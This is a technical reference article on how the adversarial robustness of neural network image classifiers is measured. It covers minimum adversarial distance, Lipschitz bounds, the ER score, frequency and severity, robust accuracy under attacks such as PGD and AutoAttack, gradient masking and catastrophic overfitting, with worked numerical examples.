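# Robustness metrics for neural networks: CLEVER, empirical robustness, loss sensitivity and certified measures

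## What is measured when a network is called robust?

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. Many classifiers are accurate on ordinary inputs but easy to fool deliberately, because a change too small for a person to notice can change the label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this effect in deep networks in 2013. An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly so that the network gives a different answer. A network is robust to the extent that small changes to its input leave its answer the same, and a robustness metric expresses that extent as a number.

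Several robustness metrics are in use, and they can differ by large factors on the same network. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), which documents an open-source library (ART) for attacking and defending models, describes robustness metrics as measuring either how much perturbation it takes to cause a misclassification or, more generally, how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the input. The first is a distance, which is what most people who ask about robustness want. The second is a slope, which takes much less computation at a given input, and much of the theory below is about getting from one to the other.

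### Logits, margins and norms

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of another class. If three classes have logits 7, 4 and 1, the margins are 3 and 6. The prediction stays the same as long as every margin is positive. When a margin reaches zero, two classes tie, and past that point the label changes. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the label at all, while a targeted attack must change it to one particular class, so the untargeted attack is always at least as easy.

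Whether a change to an input counts as small depends on how it is measured, usually with one of three norms. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives an l-infinity size of 0.01, an l2 size of 0.28 and an l1 size of 7.84. Shifting one pixel by 0.28 gives a size of 0.28 in all three norms. The two changes are equal in l2, but the first is much smaller in l-infinity and the second is much smaller in l1. A robustness figure is therefore close to meaningless unless its norm is stated.

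The minimum adversarial distance is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest change to a given input that alters the network's answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the CLEVER score, calls it the minimum adversarial distortion, and other authors call it the "decision boundary distance" or "input margin". Each input has its own distance. The distance depends on the network's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so a network that classifies a picture of a cat as a dog can have a large minimum adversarial distance at that picture.

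### A case where the distance is exact

The problem is easy to work out when the margin is linear, as in g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, where x has two coordinates. At the point x = (2, 1), the margin is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. The gradient, which lists the rates at which g changes with each coordinate, is (3, 4) everywhere. An attacker has to reduce the margin by 5 with the smallest possible change to x.

In l2, the shortest path to g = 0 runs directly against the gradient. The gradient has Euclidean length √(9 + 16) = 5, so each unit of distance reduces the margin by 5, and the distance is 5/5 = 1. The path ends at (1.4, 0.2), where g is zero.

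Under the l-infinity norm, moving both coordinates by the same amount counts as no more distance than moving one, so the attacker moves both. Each unit of distance then reduces the margin by 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 5/7 (about 0.71) and the attacker ends at (9/7, 2/7).

The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to each coordinate, so the attacker should change only x₂, which has the largest effect, 4 per unit. The distance is 5/4, and the attacker ends at (2, −0.25).

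(Strictly, each of these points is a tie, and the label changes a hair's breadth beyond it.)

In each case the answer was the margin divided by a norm of the gradient, and that norm was the dual of the one used to measure the input change. The l2 norm is its own dual, and l1 and l-infinity are duals of each other. In general, the p-norm on the input change is paired with the q-norm on the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and 1/∞ is read as zero. The dual norm appears because a linear function with gradient w can change by at most ε times the q-norm of w when the input moves by at most ε in the p-norm, and some direction achieves that maximum.

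For a linear model, the minimum adversarial distance is exactly the margin divided by the gradient norm. An ideal attack and an ideal proof would both give this distance, and every sampled gradient would be the same. The metrics differ for neural networks because those networks are nonlinear.

### Slopes that change: the Lipschitz constant

Most networks in theoretical work on robustness get their nonlinearity from the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Even one ReLU can change the margin's slope before the margin reaches zero. Suppose a network has a single input t and the margin h(t) = 5 − 5t − 15·max(0, t − 0.5), read at t = 0. The margin starts at 5 and falls by 5 per unit, as in the l2 case above. At t = 0.5 the ReLU switches on, and the margin then falls by 20 per unit. It reaches zero at t = 0.625, which is the true distance.

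Dividing the margin by the slope at the starting point gives 5/5 = 1, which is too large because adversarial examples exist well inside that distance. The safe divisor is the steepest slope anywhere the attacker might go, called the function's Lipschitz constant on that region. For a smooth function on a convex region, this constant equals the largest dual norm of the gradient there. Weng and colleagues extend this result to ReLU networks, which have kinks where no gradient exists, by using directional derivatives instead.

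If the margin can fall by at most L per unit of distance from the input, it cannot reach zero at any distance smaller than margin/L. Each rival class has its own margin and its own L, and no adversarial example exists closer to the input than the smallest of these ratios.

A global Lipschitz constant covers the whole input space. In the example it is 20, so the guaranteed distance is 5/20 = 0.25, well short of 0.625. A local Lipschitz constant covers only a ball of some radius R around the input. With R = 0.5, the ball excludes the steep stretch, so the local constant is 5 and the ratio is 5/5 = 1. But the local constant does not bound the slope beyond R, so the guarantee is the smaller of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.5, twice the global figure. If R is larger than 0.5, the ball includes part of the steep stretch and the guarantee falls back to 0.25.

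For real networks, the easiest global Lipschitz bound to compute is the product of one number per layer, the most that the layer can stretch its input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), describes this product as easy to compute but typically loose. One reason is that the product assumes the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is rarely true. The survey also reports that standard dot-product attention, used in transformers, has no finite global Lipschitz constant. A guarantee of this kind for such a model therefore requires either a local bound or a change to the attention mechanism.

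### Why nobody just computes the distance

A ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs that produce the same pattern of active and inactive units. In principle, one can therefore find the exact distance by taking the nearest point with zero margin in each region and keeping the closest. The obstacle is that the number of regions can grow like n to the power (ℓ − 1)d for a network with ℓ layers, n units per hidden layer and d input coordinates.

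Even a cleverer method almost certainly cannot avoid the enumeration in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network can imitate any Boolean formula, so finding an input that changes the output amounts to solving a logic problem of a kind already known to be hard. The opposite task, proving that no adversarial example exists, is coNP-complete. Anyone can check a claimed adversarial example by running the network once, but nobody knows of a short, easily checked proof of absence that works for every network.

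Approximating the true distance is also hard in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true distance for l1 changes, where n is here the total number of neurons. The theorem concerns the limit of large n, but for scale, ln n is about 9 for 10,000 neurons.

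Using Lipschitz constants does not avoid the problem either. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and that approximating it is NP-hard with two. For networks with few input coordinates, they find that enumerating the regions is again essentially the best possible method in terms of the number of coordinates d, assuming a standard conjecture about the hardness of logic puzzles. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, extend the l2 result to networks with one hidden layer and only positive output weights. Those networks are convex functions, so they are easy to minimise, but their steepest slope is still hard to find. The one exception is a polynomial-time method that Froese and colleagues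 give for convex networks and l1 changes. It is of limited use for classifiers, because a margin is the difference of two logits, and the difference of two convex functions is usually not convex.

All of these are worst-case results. Marro and Lombardi say that their proofs use whatever network the argument needs, whether or not training would ever produce it. But exact computation has also been slow on trained networks. They ran an exact solver on about 4,500 images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, with networks of roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The project used some 45,000 core-hours, and the solver still failed to determine the optimum for an average of 12% of the digit images and 16% of the object images. Solvers have improved since, but Luo and colleagues still describe the computation of exact local Lipschitz constants as limited to small networks.

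### Four substitutes

Every practical metric therefore reports something else in place of the minimum adversarial distance.

An upper bound is a distance at which an attack has found an adversarial example, so it is at least as large as the minimum distance. Weng and colleagues reverse this inequality in their formal definition, apparently by mistake. In the one-dimensional example, an attack that tries t = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on first succeeds at 0.7, slightly above the true minimum of 0.625. A failed attack does not show that no adversarial example exists, since a better attack might have found one.

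A lower bound is a distance within which no adversarial example exists. A certificate is a proof that such a bound holds, either with certainty or with a stated probability of error. If the proof fails at some distance, the network may still be robust at that distance.

An estimate approximates one of these quantities without a guarantee. The CLEVER score, for instance, samples gradients near the input and extrapolates to the steepest one. The samples can miss the steepest region. In the example, if the slopes were sampled within distance 1 of the starting point but none came from the steep quarter of that interval, the simplest such estimate would be 1.

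The last substitute is a proxy for smoothness, such as loss sensitivity. Loss sensitivity is the average norm of the gradient of the loss (the penalty that training is meant to reduce) with respect to the input. It measures slope at the test points themselves, so it is not in units of distance.

In the *Fast Computation* paper, Weng and colleagues compared their fast certificate, CLEVER and the best attack with the exact distance for a digit classifier with 20 neurons per layer. Averaged over 100 images, each with a random target class, the l-infinity distances were 0.0309 for the certificate, 0.0428 for CLEVER, 0.0777 for the exact calculation and 0.0806 for the attack. The attack's value was about 4% too high, while the certificate's was too low by a factor of 2.5. On a network with one more layer, these errors grew to 19% and a factor of 3.

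Marro and Lombardi found that attacks came similarly close to the exact distance on their networks, with the best result from a pool of seven methods overestimating it by 2% to 5% on average. This is encouraging, but the networks were small enough for an exact solver, and they warn that the result may not carry over to other models or defences. Weng and colleagues tested larger networks where the exact method was infeasible. On the deeper of the two digit classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer, they certified 0.0222 and attacked successfully at 0.1484, so the exact distance lies between two values that differ by a factor of more than six. The layer-by-layer global bound for the same network was 0.00007, which is valid but too small to be useful in practice.

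Gradient masking, a failure that affects several metrics at once, is any property of a model that makes its gradients useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist. Suppose the linear margin above were replaced with a step function that is +5 where g is positive and −5 where it is negative. The boundary would not move, and the l2 distance at (2, 1) would still be 1. But the gradient would be zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack would have no direction to follow, and a metric that averages or samples gradients would make the model appear perfectly smooth. A valid certificate would remain correct because it has to account for the jump.

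The table classifies the measures covered in this reference. When a measure is a share of a test set, the bound applies to the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and robustly at the chosen distance. "ER score" refers to the metric ART calls "empirical robustness".

| Measure | Kind of number | Describes |
|---|---|---|
| ER score (mean relative size of successful attack perturbations) | Average built from upper bounds | A test set |
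| Robust accuracy under a given attack | Upper bound on a share | A test set |
| Loss sensitivity | Proxy for smoothness | A test set |
| CLEVER score | Estimate of a lower bound, no guarantee | One input |
| Certified radius, deterministic | Lower bound, proved outright | One input |
| Certified radius, randomized smoothing | Lower bound for a noise-averaged version of the network, with a stated probability of error | One input |
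| Certified accuracy at a given radius | Lower bound on a share | A test set |
| Average certified radius (ACR) | Average of lower bounds, with misclassified inputs counted as zero | A test set |

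## What does the empirical robustness score report?

The empirical robustness (ER) score is the average size of an attack's successful changes to inputs, each measured relative to the size of the input. The idea comes from *DeepFool* by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), who wanted an attack accurate enough to approximate the minimum adversarial distance.

### DeepFool

When the margin is linear, a formula gives the nearest point where it reaches zero. DeepFool applies that formula to a network as if the network were linear, moves to the point it gives, and tries again from there if the label has not changed:

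1. At the current point, compute the margin over each rival class and the gradient of that margin.
2. Divide each margin by the norm of its gradient to predict the distance to a tie with that class. Pick the class with the smallest result.
3. Move straight to the predicted tie. In l2, this means moving against the gradient by the distance just computed.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go back to the first step.

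The perturbation is the sum of all the moves, multiplied by 1.02 because the moves tend to end on the boundary rather than past it.

On the linear margin from the previous section, DeepFool needs one move of length 1 and returns 1.02. Suppose instead that the margin starts at 5 and falls by 5 per unit up to t = 0.5, then by 2.5 per unit. The first move reaches t = 1, where the margin is still 1.25. The second move adds 1.25/2.5 = 0.5 and lands exactly on the boundary at t = 1.5.

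The method does worse when the slope steepens. In the earlier example, where the slope goes from 5 to 20 at t = 0.5, the first move again goes to t = 1. The label has already changed there, so DeepFool stops and returns 1.02, although the true distance is 0.625. It never goes back to look for a closer point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the algorithm is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. On their networks, it typically stopped after fewer than three moves.

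The DeepFool paper defines the average robustness of a classifier as the mean of ‖r(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ over the test set, where r(x) is the perturbation that DeepFool finds for input x. It compares this with the same average for the fast gradient sign method, an earlier attack by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. That method takes a single step, changing every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss. The test images were handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet).

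| Network | DeepFool, l2 | Fast gradient sign, l2 | DeepFool, l-infinity | Fast gradient sign, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – | – |

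The l2 figures differ by factors of about 3.5 to 25, but they somewhat overstate the older attack's disadvantage. It changes every pixel equally, which gives a perturbation that is small in l-infinity but large in l2, and the gap shrinks to a factor of two or three when measured in l-infinity. The older attack also had to use one ε for a whole dataset, the smallest that caused 90% of the images to be misclassified, so easy images received far larger changes than they needed. The optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 came much closer to DeepFool (0.25 against 0.20 for LeNet on MNIST), but it took more than 4 seconds per image against DeepFool's 0.11.

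The two ImageNet rows are the most worrying for comparing models, because CaffeNet is more robust than GoogLeNet when measured with DeepFool but less robust when measured with the fast gradient sign method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained the Network in Network model further on fast gradient sign examples. The benefit of this training looked larger when they measured it with the fast gradient sign method than with DeepFool, and a loss of robustness after the first extra epoch did not show up.

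DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label rather than any such change within a fixed limit. Later attacks of this kind mostly improve on it by continuing the search after the label first changes. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's 2017 attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to change the label, and repeats the search with different weights on the penalty. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack of 2021 limits the size of the change, lowering the limit when the current point is adversarial and raising it when the point is not, so it approaches the boundary from both sides. In the steepening example, it could move back from 1 towards 0.625. Mura et al. (2025) automated the tuning of this attack's optimiser and step-size schedule, and tested the result on 12 robust models. So even a good attack depends on its settings, and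 it also depends on its code, since some published implementations of well-known attacks are suboptimal or return incorrect results.

### The formula in ART

Nicolae and colleagues define the ER score for a classifier C, an untargeted attack and n test inputs. Write x′ᵢ for the input xᵢ after the attack, and let I be the set of inputs whose predicted label changed, so that C(x′ᵢ) ≠ C(xᵢ). Then

ER = (1/|I|) · Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ₚ / ‖xᵢ‖ₚ, with the sum taken over the inputs in I only.

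The norm p is the one the attack uses, or l2 if the attack does not specify one. The score averages over only the successful attacks, unlike the average in the DeepFool paper, which covered the whole test set, although Nicolae and colleagues present the two as the same.

For this score, an attack succeeds if it changes the model's prediction, even if the new prediction is correct. The function does not take the true labels as an argument.

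The reference page for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* describes the result as equivalent to the minimal perturbation that an attacker must introduce. That is true only if the attack finds minimal perturbations. If it makes every change the same l-infinity size ε, and every image contains a fully white pixel with value 1, then every ratio in the sum is ε (ignoring pixels that hit the end of their range), so the score is the ε the user chose. Trying increasing sizes on each input avoids this, though the result is only as precise as the spacing between sizes.

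A user picks the attack by giving a key from a built-in list called SUPPORTED_METHODS, so the metric may not accept every attack in the library. The reference page does not list the keys or give the value that the function returns when no attack succeeds. Anyone relying on the score should check both in the code of their installed version.

If no attack succeeds, |I| is zero and the formula gives 0/0, so the programmer has to choose a value to return. A function with the same name and formula in another library, Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.metrics.classification._binary_classification*, returns 0.0. On the score's scale, zero means that the attacker needed no change, so a model that survived every attack gets the worst possible score. MindSpore (2019) has a metric that averages the visual similarity of successful adversarial images to their originals. It returns −1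 when no attack succeeds, which is unlikely to be mistaken for a measurement.

### The inputs that resisted

Each ratio in the sum is an upper bound, and a weak attack makes it too large. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) attributes some of the overestimated robustness in published defences to researchers running existing attacks for too few iterations or with unsuitable settings.

The ER score is an upper bound on the average distance only for the inputs in I, not for all of the model's inputs. The formula leaves out the inputs that the attack failed to break, which are likely to have the largest distances. This omission pushes the score down, while the attack's overestimates of the distances in I push it up. The score alone is not enough to determine which error is larger.

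Suppose an attack with a relative size limit of 0.05 succeeds against model A on 90 of 100 inputs, at a mean relative size of 0.02. Against model B, it succeeds only on the 10 weakest inputs, at a mean of 0.01. Because ER averages only over successful attacks, it rates A twice as robust as B (0.02 versus 0.01), even though the attack fails on 90 inputs for B and only 10 for A. Estimating how long patients live from only those who died during a study has the same flaw, since it makes a treatment look worse if it saves everyone but the sickest.

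One simple correction is to count every surviving input at the limit, 0.05. A's average becomes (90 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.05)/100 = 0.023, and B's becomes (10 × 0.01 + 90 × 0.05)/100 = 0.046, so B now correctly ranks above A. The attack's failures no longer count against a model, but the correction still assumes that an input has no adversarial example within the limit if the attack didn't find one.

Some software addresses this problem by reporting more numbers. The package documented in *Robustness metrics* reports how many attacks succeeded and how many failed, along with the mean distance for the successes. HEART (2024), a library that extends ART, returns the clean accuracy, the accuracy under attack and the mean perturbation over all inputs. That mean also needs careful interpretation, because it includes whatever perturbation the attack left on inputs where it failed. If the attack returned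 such an input unchanged, the successful defence counts as zero in the average.

### Bright images and fragile ones

Dividing by the norm of the input keeps the ratio the same whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. Unfortunately, it also makes the score depend on brightness.

A black image of 784 pixels, 100 of them white with value 1, has an l2 norm of √100 = 10, so an adversarial change of size 1 contributes 0.1 to the average. If we invert the image and put a layer in front of the network that inverts it back, the classifier makes the same decisions and the adversarial change still has size 1. The attack is exactly as hard as before, but the image now has 684 white pixels and a norm of about 26.2, so the contribution falls to 0.038.

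Shifting the pixel range has a similar effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, a uniform mid-grey image has norm zero, so the ratio is undefined. These problems are milder in l-infinity, where the divisor is the largest absolute pixel value, which is often the same for most of a dataset. In l2, two models' ER scores are comparable only if both use the same images and the same scaling. Even then, dark images count for more than bright ones, and the mix of dark and bright images can differ because each model has its own set I.

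The mean also doesn't show how much the distances vary across inputs. Suppose an attack breaks all 100 inputs of two models. For the first model, every relative distance is 0.02. For the second, 50 inputs have a distance of 0.001 and 50 have 0.039. Both models score 0.02, but an attacker limited to a distance of 0.002 breaks none of the first model's inputs and half of the second's.

### Frequency and severity

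A year after DeepFool, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, proposed reporting two numbers instead of one. Both depend on a chosen limit ε, beyond which adversarial examples do not matter. With ρ(x) for the minimum adversarial distance of an input x:

- Adversarial frequency is the probability that ρ(x) ≤ ε, or in practice the share of test inputs with an adversarial example within ε.
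- Adversarial severity is the expected value of ρ(x) among the inputs with ρ(x) ≤ ε.

Severity is a confusing name, because a smaller number means a more severe problem. Like an ER score, it is a mean over broken inputs only, although it doesn't divide the distance by the input norm. But severity is reported together with frequency. Models A and B above have frequencies of 90% and 10%, and few people who see those would prefer A because its severity is 0.02 and B's is 0.01.

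Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important than severity, which they use to distinguish between models with similar frequencies. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) gives the same advice.

They estimated ρ(x) by searching only the linear region of the ReLU network that contains x. Within that region, finding the nearest point in l-infinity distance where the top two classes tie is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently, taking about 1.5 seconds per image on LeNet. The search misses anything outside the region. In the steepening example, the region around t = 0 ends at t = 0.5, where the margin is still 2.5, so the search would find nothing. Estimated distances are therefore too large or missing, which makes the estimated frequency too low, while the estimated severity can err in either direction.

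Their MNIST results show the problem with averaging only over successful attacks. With ε = 20 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the original LeNet had a frequency of 7.15% and a severity of 12.4 pixel levels. After two rounds of further training on adversarial examples from the linear program, the frequency fell to 5.03%, but the severity also fell, to 11.7. By the mean over broken inputs alone, the network became slightly less robust, even though the search broke about 200 fewer of the 10,000 test images.

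Changing the attack can mislead in the same way. On the original LeNet, the 2013 method of Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples within the limit for only 1.32% of the images, at a mean of 11.9. The linear program found more than five times as many, at a mean of 12.4. So the stronger attack produced the more flattering average, because the extra inputs it broke were mostly harder ones. (This did not happen on every network they tested, which makes it difficult to correct for.)

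Frequency φ and severity μ also give the corrected average from the example with models A and B. If every distance above ε counts as ε, the mean distance is φμ + (1 − φ)ε. For LeNet, this mean is 19.46 before the extra training and 19.58 after it, a small improvement.

The pair of statistics is still unreliable when the attack used to compute it is weak. Bastani and colleagues also trained LeNet for two rounds on examples from the 2013 method. The frequency fell from 1.32% to 0.99% when measured by that method, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured by the linear program. The training had mostly made the network resistant to the attack used in training.

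The name "adversarial severity" does not always refer to the same quantity. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses it for the expected minimum distance over all inputs, with no limit ε. That average includes inputs that resist attack, so its values are not comparable with those of Bastani and colleagues.

Severity is still a mean, so it can hide a fragile minority of inputs. The remedy is to plot the frequency at many values of ε, as Bastani et al. and Mura et al. do. This takes little compute with a minimum-norm attack, because one distance per input is enough to draw the whole curve. For the two models that scored 0.02, one curve stays at zero until ε reaches 0.02 and then jumps to 100%, while the other is already at 50% when ε is 0.001.

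## How far can accuracy under attack be trusted?

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack and perturbation limit. The true robust accuracy at a limit ε is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose minimum adversarial distance ρ(x) is greater than ε. An attack that misses some adversarial examples can give a figure above the true robust accuracy.

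### One point on a curve

True robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy (the accuracy on unchanged inputs) when ε is 0, and falls as ε grows. Published figures are usually for a single value of ε. For CIFAR-10, this is usually 8/255 in l-infinity, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on its scale from 0 to 255.

A mean minimum distance summarises the whole curve instead. If misclassified inputs count as zero, the mean equals the area under the curve. (The ER score is a looser relative of this, since it averages relative distances over broken inputs only.)

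Robust accuracy at a single perturbation limit can rank two networks differently from the area under the curve of robust accuracy against the limit. Suppose networks A and B classify every input correctly, so that this area equals the mean minimum distance to an adversarial example. Every input of A has a minimum distance of 0.04, while half of B's inputs have 0.01 and half have 0.09. B has the larger mean, 0.05 against 0.04. But at a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B only 50%. At a limit of 0.05, A drops to zero and B is still at 50%.

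Accuracy curves for real networks can also cross. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) compared two CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial examples, one with perturbations of up to 8/255 and the other with up to 16/255. The network trained with the smaller limit was more accurate on clean images (66.0% against 53.5%) but less accurate under a multi-step attack, both at 8/255 (29.5% against 38.0%) and at 16/255 (8.0% against 23.0%).

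Testing at several limits avoids relying on just one. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested their models at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and also asked people to spot altered images. People almost always missed the smallest changes and noticed the larger ones fairly often. Accuracy measured only at 8/255 therefore leaves out the attacks that are hardest for people to see.

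### Why one attack is not enough

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with many smaller ones. Each step changes the input in a direction that increases the loss, then moves it back within the allowed perturbation if it has gone outside. PGD-50 takes 50 steps, often from each of several random starting points.

Gradient masking can make PGD fail for a numerical reason, even when the network has no defence. PGD usually uses the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as the total probability of the wrong classes falls. With the logits 7, 4 and 1 from earlier, that probability is about 5%. Multiplying all the logits by 100 reduces it to roughly 10 to the power −130, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, although every label and every minimum adversarial distance is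 unchanged.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is a suite of four attacks that need no tuning by the user:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that uses cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size.
- APGD-DLR does the same with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. For a correctly classified input, this compares the gap between the top two logits with the gap between the first and third. For logits 7, 4 and 1, the ratio is 3/6, and it is still 3/6 after multiplying everything by 100.
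- FAB is a minimum-norm attack. Like DeepFool, it heads for the predicted boundary, but it also moves back towards the original input to shorten the change.
- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a mistake. It needs the network's output scores but no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Suppose one attack breaks 40 of 100 images, and another breaks 35, including 10 that the first missed. Separately, they give robust accuracies of 60% and 65%, but together they give 50%.

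Redgrave and Czajka argue that gradient masking is unlikely to inflate an AutoAttack score, because the attacks are varied and one of them, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. In the step-function example from the opening section, PGD could not move because the margin's gradient was zero almost everywhere. But with an l-infinity limit of 0.8 around the point (2, 1), one of the four corners of the allowed square lies across the boundary, and an attack that tries corners at random soon finds it.

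A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates rather than two, and there a blind search covers much less of the space. Two published defences in Gomes's tests, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, kept 73.5% and 67.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. They kept almost the same, 73% and 67%, under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone. AutoAttack brought both down to 39%. So a researcher who checked PGD against this one gradient-free attack would have found nothing wrong. (Gomes's percentages come in steps of half a point or more, which suggests a sample of about 200 images, but a gap of 30 points is far too large to be sampling noise.)

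RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, also uses AutoAttack as its standard test. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) say that two approaches dominate the strongest results on CIFAR images: adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, and purification, which tries to clean the input before classifying it. Top results from adversarial training take a lot of data and computation. The largest pipeline they cite used 300 million unique images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A leaderboard position changes as new entries arrive and applies to only one dataset, norm and perturbation limit, so anyone quoting it should give all three and the date.

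### How much the choice of attack matters

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) studies fast adversarial training, which makes training examples with one gradient step instead of many. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training with the paper's own method, lᵖ-FGSM, gave 51.31% robust accuracy under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

That nine-point gap may be partly due to differences between separately trained networks, since clean accuracy was 81.67% in the PGD-50 test and 79.81% in the AutoAttack test. The results for RS-FGSM, a competing method that adds random noise before its single step, also suggest separate networks. It scored 0.00% under PGD-50 and 35.77% under AutoAttack, which would be very strange for one network because AutoAttack is normally the harder test.

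A second set of experiments in the same paper gives a cleaner comparison because it applies every attack to the same networks. It follows the FastAT Benchmark, a common protocol for fast training methods. Mehouachi and Jabari trained the networks for the two lᵖ-FGSM rows below, and the other rows are the benchmark's published values. All values are averages over three training runs of a small network (ResNet-18) at 8/255.

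| Training method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with averaged weights | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% |
| lᵖ-FGSM with a noisy start and a consistency term | 78.23% | 56.12% | 49.62% |
| lᵖ-FGSM | 82.18% | 51.97% | 46.77% |
| PGD training | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 51.46% | 38.33% |

SSAT, another fast method, scores 5 points higher than ordinary PGD training under PGD-50 but 6 points lower under AutoAttack. The extended version of lᵖ-FGSM has the highest PGD-50 score in the benchmark but is not first under AutoAttack. The drop from PGD-50 to AutoAttack ranges from 2 points to almost 15 across the benchmark's methods, so subtracting a standard amount from an old PGD figure does not correct it.

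### Catastrophic overfitting

The most extreme result in Mehouachi and Jabari's tests came from a network trained on plain FGSM examples at 8/255. It classified 84.89% of clean images correctly, the most of the four methods compared, but 0.00% under AutoAttack.

In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained with a single-step attack stays robust to single-step attacks but suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step ones. FGSM, a single-step attack, tests the network at only one point, a full step of size ε from the input. Suppose the margin is 5 at the input, falls below zero halfway to that point, and climbs back to 5 at the end. FGSM misses the dip and finds no adversarial example, but an attack with smaller steps finds one. Training with FGSM doesn't penalise the dip because it uses only the end point.

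Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction and found that, in networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply close to the input and then fell rapidly. He also tested two networks trained with the same FGSM recipe, one of which had overfitted catastrophically. The overfitted network had 73.0% accuracy under FGSM, against 33.5% for the other, but 0.0% under AutoAttack, against 26.0%. Anyone who chose between them using FGSM, the attack used in training, would have picked the wrong one. Another network, trained with FGSM at 16/255, was more accurate on images attacked with FGSM at that limit (88.5%) than on clean images (71.0%).

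Researchers have not settled on a cause. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) links the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples, which are training examples that are supposed to mislead the network but don't. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Lin found that suppressing these examples can prevent the collapse. Lin also describes the network as learning a "pseudo-robust shortcut", a way of passing the single-step test without becoming robust. Perturbing the weights during training disrupts this shortcut.

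Mehouachi and Jabari measure how the gradient spreads over the input's d coordinates with a participation ratio, (l1 norm / l2 norm)². The ratio is d if the gradient is equally large in every coordinate, and 1 if only one coordinate is nonzero. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step is the square root of this ratio divided by d. If the gradient of a CIFAR-10 image is concentrated evenly on 31 of the 3,072 coordinates, the cosine is √(31/3072), or about 0.10. FGSM still changes all 3,072 by the same amount, so nearly all of its step goes to coordinates where the gradient is negligible.

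In their experiments, the ratio dropped sharply as the collapse began, but that alone could be a symptom rather than a cause. Better evidence comes from lᵖ-FGSM, which makes the training step follow the gradient more closely when gradients are concentrated. It avoided the collapse on CIFAR-10, including in a run of 200 epochs. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it still collapsed late in training under the FastAT protocol with the setting chosen for CIFAR-10.

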